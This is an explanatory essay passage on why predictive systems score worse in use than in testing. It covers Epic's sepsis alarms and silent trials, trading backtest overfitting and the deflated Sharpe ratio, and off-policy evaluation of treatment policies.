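Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on three sites. A University of Michigan team then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alarms in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. A flagged patient had a 12 percent chance of having sepsis. Alarms are most useful for patients whom doctors are slow to treat, and the model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7 percent of all the patients with sepsis.

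*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. For version 1 of the sepsis model, the areas under the curve at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so Michigan's poor result was not unusual. The table compares Epic's figures with the pooled ones for the five tools that had more than one outside study.

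| Tool | Area reported by Epic | Pooled area from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient No-Show | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five pooled figures are lower than Epic's, but by very different amounts. Epic's figure for the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, nearly matched the pooled one. The end-of-life comparison looks worse than it is because two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients. The third covered more than 200,000 people aged 65 or older and got 0.82, which is about half as far from Epic's figure as the pooled figure is. However, Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages are lower still.

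For every tool, at least 93 percent of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so a hospital can't assume that its own result will be close to the pooled figure. TREWS, a rival to Epic's sepsis alarm, also performed worse on new patients, with an area of 0.97 in its developers' internal test and 0.88 at five hospitals, according to Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*.

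### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights everywhere. Version 2 instead combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. In Epic's internal tests, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems that had each retrained it. They set the threshold in each system so that the alarm caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

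| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarms per case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time Epic's forecast was about right or, if anything, low. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every threshold in all four systems, and version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Retraining probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Tuttle and colleagues got their 0.86 with a version that nobody had retrained.

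Even with a good area under the curve, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. MetroHealth had the best area of the four, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Thresholds also differ a lot between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than the 40 percent it missed at a threshold of 14.

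The 60 percent figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because version 2 is unreliable in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

### Why the same alarm gets different scores

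One cause is distribution shift between hospitals. Version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to detect in people who are already very ill. Results for version 2 fit this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested it on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the area under the curve was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

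The same effect can make an alarm look better than it is. In about two-thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Such patients are easy to score low, and each low score raises the area. The area was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. This probably also accounts for some of the differences between the four health systems. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon.

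Researchers also disagree about what counts as sepsis. Epic developed version 1 using cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, while Michigan's team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A 2023 study that Dutta and colleagues cite lends some support to this explanation. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an area of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range.

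Dutta and colleagues measured the effect directly by scoring the same predictions against three standard definitions. The area was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (which they had used to train the model), and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance. Although the quality-report definition gave the largest area, it counted fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, and a smaller share of the alarms was correct at any given threshold.

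Whether a study scores each prediction or each patient matters even more. A patient who stays for a week gets more than 600 predictions, and most studies reduce them to one. Tuttle and colleagues got their area of 0.86 by taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for each patient who had it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This inflates the result because it ignores any false alarms that patients with sepsis set off before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, typically about five hours, which left little time for false alarms.

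Tuttle and colleagues then scored the same patients hour by hour. Each hour they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average area under the curve fell to 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell to 4 percent, or 24 false alarms for every true one. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after it went off, as many hospitals do, the area fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could then silence a later correct one.

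These hourly results are unusually poor. Dutta and colleagues also scored each prediction against the next eight hours and got 0.84. However, their model was retrained for local patients, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged a separate area for each hour of the stay, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not improve their model's result. The score per patient is reasonable for a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but for an alarm that interrupts a nurse, the score per prediction is closer to what the nurse will experience.

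Some correct predictions also come too late to be useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations using three cut-off times. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment.

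Version 1's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. The model then appeared to predict something the doctor already suspected, a problem called *label leakage*. Part of the fall to 0.47 may instead be due to hospitals having less data on a patient early in the stay.

Version 2 does better on this test. Its area fell by 1 to 3 percentage points in the four health systems when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before clinicians acted. Dutta and colleagues also concluded there was no significant loss, but that is a generous reading of their results, because under Sepsis-3 the area dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

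Even the official onset of sepsis may be too late a benchmark. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Emory, the typical correct alarm came about two hours before onset, five hours later than the surveyed clinicians' average. The alarm still came a median of 1.4 hours before staff ordered anything, so doctors seem to act later at the bedside than they recommend in a survey.

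### Silent trials

Hospitals can find many of these problems before staff receive any alarms. In a *silent trial*, or shadow trial, the algorithm runs on data from current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent trial as the minimum before a hospital starts using one of Epic's tools.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault that a silent trial exposed in a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery for a blockage. The model's area under the curve was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection, but 0.50 in a silent trial on new patients, because it now labelled every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger, and more of them had blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file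 format. The old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the area to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. More testing on the original collection would not have revealed the fault, because all of those images were JPEGs.

A silent trial also shows a hospital how many alarms to expect. In the Mass General Brigham silent trial, version 2 at a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21 percent of all visits and caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, with about nine flagged patients for each real case. The hospitals could decide whether catching those cases justified that many alarms before interrupting anyone. However, there is no agreed way to run such a trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers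 found huge variations in how hospitals conduct silent trials and what they measure.

A silent trial can't measure how staff will respond to an alarm. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, makes the same point about workloads and clinical decisions. Nurses may start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Doctors may also order more tests and treatment because of it, which can change the data researchers use to score it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alarm leads a doctor to do both for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, the records may show a case of sepsis and a correct alarm. Conversely, if prompt treatment prevents organ dysfunction, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and a useful alarm looks false.

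Silent trials avoid both errors but can make another. When staff completely miss a case of sepsis and never treat it, the records show no sepsis. The trial then counts a correct silent alarm for that patient as false, even though the alarm is meant to help such patients.

Wong and colleagues had to study live alarms because the four health systems already relied on the sepsis model and could not turn it off for a trial. They acknowledge that staff reactions to the alarms may have inflated version 2's accuracy. A large distortion is unlikely, because recorded sepsis was about as common after the switch to version 2 as before, and staff were already used to alarms from version 1. But version 1 had been affecting what doctors ordered for years, and the comparison can't rule out its influence.

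None of these areas shows whether patients are better off. Off-policy evaluation is the method for estimating that from records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, that multiple organisations had published on version 1's positive effect on patients. Dutta and colleagues count only one study with a potential improvement in outcomes, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 percent lower after the alarm was introduced. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff paying more attention to sepsis may have started to record milder cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if the alarm had saved nobody.

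## Trading strategies: backtests and live returns

A trading firm can test thousands of strategies on the same past prices and keep the one with the best score, whereas a hospital usually tests one or two sepsis alarms. The winning strategy's score is probably due in part to luck. If the firm then puts enough money behind the strategy, its own trades can move the prices it is trying to predict. A sepsis alarm can also affect the records used to score it, but traders have a financial reason to copy a profitable strategy that nobody has to copy an alarm.

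### How a backtest works

A *backtest* is a replay of a trading strategy on past prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of holding a stock whenever its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one. To test this rule, an analyst first sets the two periods, say 20 and 100 days. For each past day, a program calculates both averages from the prices known by then and decides whether to hold the stock the next day. It then records the strategy's gain or loss for that next day, minus trading costs. The result is the series of daily returns the strategy would have earned if its trades had not affected prices.

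A backtest must use only information that was available at the time of each simulated trade. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives the example of a headline published five minutes after the market closes, which cannot have informed a trade at that day's close. The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* points out that every number in a backtest also depends on the analyst's choices, such as the set of stocks, the day for adjusting the portfolio and the definition of the signal.

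The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. The annual version is:

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the excess return per period, and q is the number of periods in a year. A higher Sharpe ratio is better. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 0.05 percent a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.79 over a year of 252 trading days.

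A Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y when the true ratio is near zero, or 0.45 for five years of data. Only a longer period makes the estimate more precise, so recording returns hourly instead of daily doesn't help.

### Backtest scores and later results

Quantopian ran an online platform where people could write and backtest trading strategies. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with at least six months of later performance for each. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and portfolio features such as hedging were better predictors.

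The 2.5 percent figure makes backtests look a little worse than they are, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely. The standard error over half a year is about 1.4. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only about 11 percent of the variation in six-month results. The backtests still fell well short of that limit.

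Wiecki and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on many features of each backtest, and it explained 17 percent of the variation among strategies left out of its training. Quantpedia's *Quantopian's Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms* quotes their warning that the model may have learned which kinds of strategy did well in that period.

Banks use backtests to sell strategies to pension funds and other large investors. These strategies are good test cases because the bank typically can't change their rules after launch. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) describes a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 such strategies from 15 banks, with an average of 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading,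 and the median fall in the ratio was 73 percent. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Complex strategies have more settings to adjust, which probably gave their designers more ways to fit the past by accident.

A much larger study, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), found a similar fall. It compared the year before launch with the year after for about 1,700 strategies that ten institutions launched between 2009 and 2025. With every strategy rescaled to 10 percent volatility, the average return fell from 4.1 percent to 1.0 percent, equivalent to a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. The backtest figure of 0.41 is much lower than the 1.20 in the older study, partly because Liu used only the last year of each backtest. Neither study includes strategies that a bank tested but never launched.

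In Liu's data, a strategy with a backtest return 10 percentage points higher than another's earned about 1.4 points more after launch. Most of that advantage seems to come from market conditions that similar strategies shared. When Liu measured each strategy against the average of others of its type, the advantage shrank to about 0.3 points. Some of that drop may be due to a change of units, because Liu adjusted live returns for volatility in the first comparison but not in the second.

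Strategies launched after an unusually weak year for their type did about 0.8 points better live than in the backtest, while those launched after unusually strong years did 3.5 to 4.5 points worse. Liu therefore recommends subtracting 5 points from the expected return for every standard deviation by which the previous year beat the long-run average. That deduction looks too large. In a normal distribution, the top fifth averages about 2.8 standard deviations above the bottom fifth, so a gap of about 5 points between the extremes supports a deduction of about 2 points per standard deviation.

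Backtests were less biased about risk. Volatility was worse after launch for 49 percent of strategies and conditional value at risk for 51 percent, so backtests overestimated these measures about as often as they underestimated them. Maximum drawdown was worse for 54 percent. These figures hardly support Liu's conclusion that investors who rely on backtested volatility will take positions that are too large, but they also don't show that the forecast for any one strategy was accurate. Still, volatility should be easier to forecast than return. If volatility is stable, a year of daily data is enough to estimate it to within about 5 percent, while the average return remains very uncertain.

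Liu also trained models on earlier launches to predict which later ones would fail. Among strategies designed mainly to earn returns, the area under the ROC curve was 0.81 for picking out those whose live returns fell furthest below their backtests, but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for picking out those that lost money. The 0.81 is less impressive than it looks, because a very high backtest return leaves more room for live returns to fall below it.

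### The best of a thousand useless strategies

Suppose a firm backtests 1,000 strategies on five years of data, and none of them has any skill, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The measured ratios will spread out around zero with a standard deviation of 0.45. About half the strategies will look profitable, and the firm will keep the best one. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the expected best of N independent strategies, measured in standard errors:

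E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Z⁻¹(x) is the value below which a share x of a standard normal distribution lies, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 1,000 strategies, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 3.09 and 3.38, and their weighted average is about 3.25. Multiplying by the standard error of 0.45 gives a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.45. That is higher than the median backtested ratio in the study of 215 bank strategies, even though the expected ratio on new data is zero.

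The firm can fool itself by testing far fewer than 1,000 strategies. With five years of data, the expected ratio of the best strategy is 0.70 among ten with no skill, 1 among 45, and about 2.2 among a million. More data lowers these figures, but slowly. The firm would need between 10 and 11 years of prices to keep the expected best of 1,000 down to 1.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many trials could have produced the banks' results. Over 10.7 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31. If every strategy a bank considered had a true ratio equal to the live median, also 0.31, the best of about 300 would have an expected backtest ratio of 1.20. A bank could easily run 300 backtests, but outsiders don't know how many it ran. Liu's results also suggest that favourable market conditions explain some of the gap.

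*Backtest overfitting* means choosing or adjusting a strategy until it fits chance patterns in past data. Wiecki and colleagues found direct evidence of it. The more backtests a Quantopian user had run on a strategy, the further its later Sharpe ratio fell below the one in the backtest.

A common precaution is to hold back part of the data and test the chosen strategy on it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, doubt that this works well in finance. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in the years they hold back, and that knowledge can influence the strategy's design even if they never test it on those years. If the strategy fails, they can change it and retest it on the same data, which gradually becomes part of what they use to choose the strategy. Data is also scarce. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using the method with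 fewer than 1,000 observations, and a strategy that trades weekly would need about 20 years to collect that many.

### Correcting for discarded trials

The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, proposed by Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compares a backtest with the best result that luck would be expected to produce. The analyst first calculates a benchmark, SR₀, by multiplying E[max] by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated ratio is then:

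DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) / s), where s = √((1 − g₃ × SR + ¼(g₄ − 1) × SR²) / (T − 1))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, T is the number of returns, and the Sharpe ratios are per period rather than per year. The skewness of the returns, g₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis, g₄, is higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase s, so a strategy with occasional large losses needs a higher Sharpe ratio to pass. A result near 1 means that luck is unlikely to explain the strategy's Sharpe ratio.

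Suppose a firm tests 1,000 strategies and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 over five years. If the firm reports all 1,000 trials, the benchmark is the Sharpe ratio that the best of them would be expected to reach by luck alone. That is also 1.45, so the deflated ratio is 0.5. If the firm reports only the winning trial, the benchmark is zero and the deflated ratio is over 0.999, even though the returns are the same. An investor who doesn't know about the other 999 trials can't calculate the correct deflated ratio.

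Counting the trials isn't simple, even for an honest firm. A rule with periods of 20 and 100 days will make nearly the same trades as one with periods of 21 and 100, so 1,000 such variations may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent strategies. Counting each variation as a separate trial would set the benchmark too high. The firm should also count ideas that its researchers rejected after an informal look at the same prices, but few people write these down.

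The *probability of backtest overfitting* requires even fuller records. It is the chance that, of all the strategies tried, the one that scores best on one set of data will rank below the median on another. To estimate it, the analyst cuts the period into equal blocks and assigns half to a selection set and the rest to a test set. The analyst then picks the best strategy on the selection set, notes its rank on the test set, and repeats this for every possible division. With 16 blocks, the default in fynance's *pbo* tool, there are 12,870 divisions. The estimate is the share of divisions in which the winner ranks in the bottom half on the test set. If none of the strategies has any skill, this will be about 50 percent, because performance on one half of the data doesn't predict performance on the other.

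Calculating the deflated ratio requires the number of independent trials and the spread of their scores. Calculating the probability of overfitting requires the full return series of every strategy the firm tried, including those it discarded. Investors rarely get this information because, according to Bailey and colleagues, published backtests almost never state the number of trials. Even with perfect records, all the blocks of data come from the past. If every strategy benefited from ten years of falling interest rates, the winner could do well in both halves of the data and badly when rates rose.

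Backtests of strategies that use language models have a further problem, because the model's training data may describe what happened to prices in the test period. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT‑4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by almost the same amount. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower in the 2024 period. This is weak evidence, because luck alone can easily change a six-month Sharpe ratio by more than 1, and five agents that share a model are likely to do well or badly together.

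Their other experiments give more direct evidence that the models had memorized the past. GPT‑4o and two other models scored above 85 percent on average on questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers changed the news, prices and other data given to the agents, 69 to 82 percent of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Neither the deflated Sharpe ratio nor the probability of overfitting would reveal this memorization, because it may cover every block.

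Studies covered in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) suggest that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work, but training it only on earlier text does. Researchers can also test on current prices, which no model can have read about. But *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* notes that they can't repeat such a test, because each trading day happens only once.

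### When the market reacts

A strategy can also fail after a sound backtest. If it correctly predicts that a stock will rise, its users will buy the stock and push the price up, leaving less profit for anyone who buys later. A backtest measures what *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) calls a forecaster's *historical risk*, its error on a market it doesn't affect, but not its *deployment risk*, its error when people trade on its forecasts.

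Schmitt shows with a simple model that the forecaster with the lower historical risk can have the higher deployment risk. Let H be a signal that traders can see, such as a piece of company news, and suppose that the price would change by H plus some random noise if nobody traded on it. An accurate forecaster predicts H, while a cautious one predicts a quarter of H. When people trade on a forecast of c × H, the price change becomes:

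Y = H − γαcH + noise

Here α measures how widely people use the forecaster, and γ is the strength of the market's reaction (unrelated to the γ in the formula for the best of N). The mean squared error is then (c(1 + γα) − 1)² plus the variance of the noise. With Schmitt's example values of γ = 1.35 and a noise variance of 0.25, the errors are:

| Use of the forecaster (α) | Error of the accurate forecaster | Error of the cautious forecaster |
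|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The order reverses when α passes about 0.44. By α = 1, trading on the accurate forecast has turned the price change negative, to −0.35H, so its users lose money on average. The cautious forecaster becomes more accurate as its use spreads, because the market's reaction brings the price change closer to its low forecast. Each column assumes everyone who trades on a forecast uses the same forecaster, so the table compares two different markets.

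The values of γ and α are invented, so the example isn't evidence of how strongly any real market reacts. Schmitt shows more generally that no amount of passive data can supply that evidence. Suppose the price change is μ(H) + βA + noise, where μ(H) is the part the signal predicts, A is the size of the firm's trade and β is the effect of trading on the price. The firm wasn't trading in the historical data, so A was always zero and the data would look the same whether β was zero or enormous.

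To estimate β, the firm has to trade and vary its trades for reasons unrelated to the market, for example by randomly changing the size or timing of its orders. It can then compare price changes after large and small orders. Schmitt proves that the error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trades if the effect is linear and short-lived. Real price effects tend to grow more slowly than order size, so a straight line fitted to small orders could overstate the effect of large ones.

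Many traders can safely ignore the difference between the two risks, because Schmitt also shows that it is small when the trades have little effect on prices. A simple rule that controls billions of dollars may move prices far more than a very complicated model that manages a few thousand, which will hardly move them.

### Telling overfitting from market reaction

Overfitting and market reaction both make live results worse than the backtest. An overfitted strategy never worked as well as its score suggested, and it would do worse on new data even if nobody traded on it. Market reaction, by contrast, reduces the profits of a strategy that did work.

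Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tried to separate the effects of overfitting from those of other traders exploiting the same strategy. They studied 72 stock-picking strategies from academic journals and reproduced a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 for 60 of them. After publication, the ratios of these 60 fell by 43 percent on average. The year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation in how far they fell, with newer strategies doing worse. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended heavily on a few stocks, explained another 15 percent. Measures of how easily other traders could exploit a strategy explained almost none of the remaining variation.

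That seems to favour overfitting as the explanation, and Liu cites the paper as showing that overfitting caused most of the decline, but the results don't establish this. The performance of newer strategies may have fallen more because researchers had searched the same data harder, or because traders had become quicker to copy published ideas, and the year of publication can't distinguish between the two.

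Liu also found that the number of similar strategies launched in the same year had no direct effect on the decline after six or twelve months. If copying were the main problem, strategies launched alongside many similar ones should have declined more. This is fairly weak evidence against market reaction, because Liu could count the launches but not the money invested. Among the Quantopian strategies, the link between the number of backtests and the later shortfall is better evidence for overfitting, since running more backtests doesn't affect the market.

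A firm with a private strategy can separate the two in stages. It can first run the strategy on new prices without trading, much as a hospital runs a silent trial. Because the firm isn't trading yet, its own trades can't explain a disappointing result. If the strategy passes, the firm can start trading in randomly varied amounts and measure the effect on prices.

However, the first stage takes a long time. The firm would need about two years of new prices to distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 1.45 from zero by two standard errors. It would need more than 40 years for a ratio of 0.31, the median live result of the 215 bank strategies.

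## Treatment and recommendation policies: estimates from logged decisions

A trading firm can replay a small strategy on past prices because its trades would hardly have changed them. Replay doesn't work for an algorithm that chooses treatments for patients or advertisements for website visitors, because its choices are meant to change what happens next. If a doctor gave a patient fluids and the candidate algorithm would have given a drug, the patient's record can't show what the drug would have done. Off-policy evaluation handled this problem for the shop with two offers, where each visit involved one decision, but many treatments involve a long series of decisions, which makes the estimate much less reliable.

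Sepsis treatment is a standard example. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. At each of up to 20 steps, a policy chooses one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The only outcome counted is whether the patient survives.

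### Weighting a series of decisions

In the shop example, each outcome's weight was a single ratio of the candidate's probability to the old program's. For a series of T decisions, the weight is the product of one such ratio per decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the candidate's probability of choosing action a in situation s, and β(a|s) is the old policy's. If record i has result Rᵢ, say 1 for survival and 0 for death, the estimate from n records is:

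V̂ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

The probability of a whole record H depends on the policy's choices and on how the patient responds to them. The responses are equally likely under both policies once the situation and the action are fixed, so they cancel, and w equals π(H)/β(H). The average of wR over everything the old policy might have produced is therefore:

Σ β(H) × [π(H)/β(H)] × R(H) = Σ π(H) × R(H)

The right-hand side is the candidate's true average result, so the estimate is unbiased. The method's main appeal is that the analyst doesn't need to know how patients respond to treatment.

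Its major weakness is high variance. Suppose each patient needs ten choices between treatments A and B. The old policy chose each treatment half the time, and the candidate would choose A 90 percent of the time. Each A in a patient's record multiplies the record's weight by 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.2.

| Number of A's in the record | Share of records under the old policy | Weight | Share of records under the candidate |
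|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 39.7 | 39% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 or fewer | 94.5% | under 0.5 | 7% |

Now suppose there are 1,000 records and every patient recovers whatever the treatment, so the true recovery rate is 100 percent. About one record should contain ten A's. There is a 38 percent chance that none does, and the estimated recovery rate then averages 65 percent. If two records do, the estimate averages 137 percent. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information is left, and here it is about seven.

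Analysts can reduce the variance with *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This also prevents an estimated recovery rate from exceeding 100 percent, but it introduces some bias. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's result under the old policy. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) explains that the estimate moves from the old policy's value towards the candidate's as records accumulate. When data is scarce, a candidate will therefore tend to look about as good as the policy it would replace, even if it is better or worse.

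Another remedy is to weight each result only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in advertising, where a visitor may click an ad on any visit, but not when the only result is whether the patient survives at the end.

### What the weights assume

As in the shop example, if the old policy never took an action that the candidate might take, the results of that action will be missing from the sum. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that the normally unbiased estimate is then too low on average, provided that results can't be negative. Underestimating is safe when the result is something good, such as clicks or survival, but dangerous when it is a count of injuries.

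The records must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't say which. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of the severe cases and 10 percent of the mild ones. The drug cuts deaths from 40 to 30 percent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent in mild ones. The death rate would therefore be 17.5 percent if everyone were treated and 25 percent if nobody were. But most of the treated patients were severely ill, so the weighted estimates are 27.5 percent for treating everyone and 13 percent for treating nobody. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the drug raises the death rate, and more records would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such cause, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians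 whether anything important is missing.

Finally, the analyst must know the old policy's probabilities. A website can log them, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each dose, so the analyst has to estimate those probabilities. Small errors compound when the ratios are multiplied together. If each ratio is 10 percent too high, a weight built from ten of them is 2.6 times too large. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that the accuracy of the evaluation depends strongly on how well calibrated the estimated probabilities are, and that neural networks can produce very poorly calibrated ones on real medical data.

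Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, tested how errors in the old policy's assumed action probabilities affect the reliability of interval estimates. In their simulated inventory problem, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability. They raised the assumed probability of five actions by one percentage point and lowered that of five others by the same amount. The share of trials in which the 95 percent intervals contained the true value fell from 98 to 84 percent for one of their two methods and from 96 to 90 percent for the other.

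### Using a model of the patients

An analyst can avoid weights by using the records to model how patients respond, then running the candidate policy on simulated patients. These estimates vary much less than weighted ones, but they may be biased. Hanna and colleagues identify two causes. The model has to extrapolate to actions that the records don't cover, and it may be of a type that can't represent the real process. The second kind of bias remains however much data there is.

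The bias can be large. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, and discounted the score by 5 percent for each step before the outcome. The doctors, who lost 21 percent of their patients, had an expected score of about 30. If nobody had died, their score would have been about 50. The model estimated a score of about 70 for a learned treatment policy. To reach that score, every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

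A *doubly robust* estimator combines a model with weights. For a single decision it is:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [m(sᵢ) + wᵢ × (Rᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here q(s, a) is the model's prediction for action a in situation s, and m(s) is its average prediction for the actions the candidate would take. The weights apply only to the model's errors, so a weight of 357 does much less harm when the model is good. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to series of decisions. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further and reported squared errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods.

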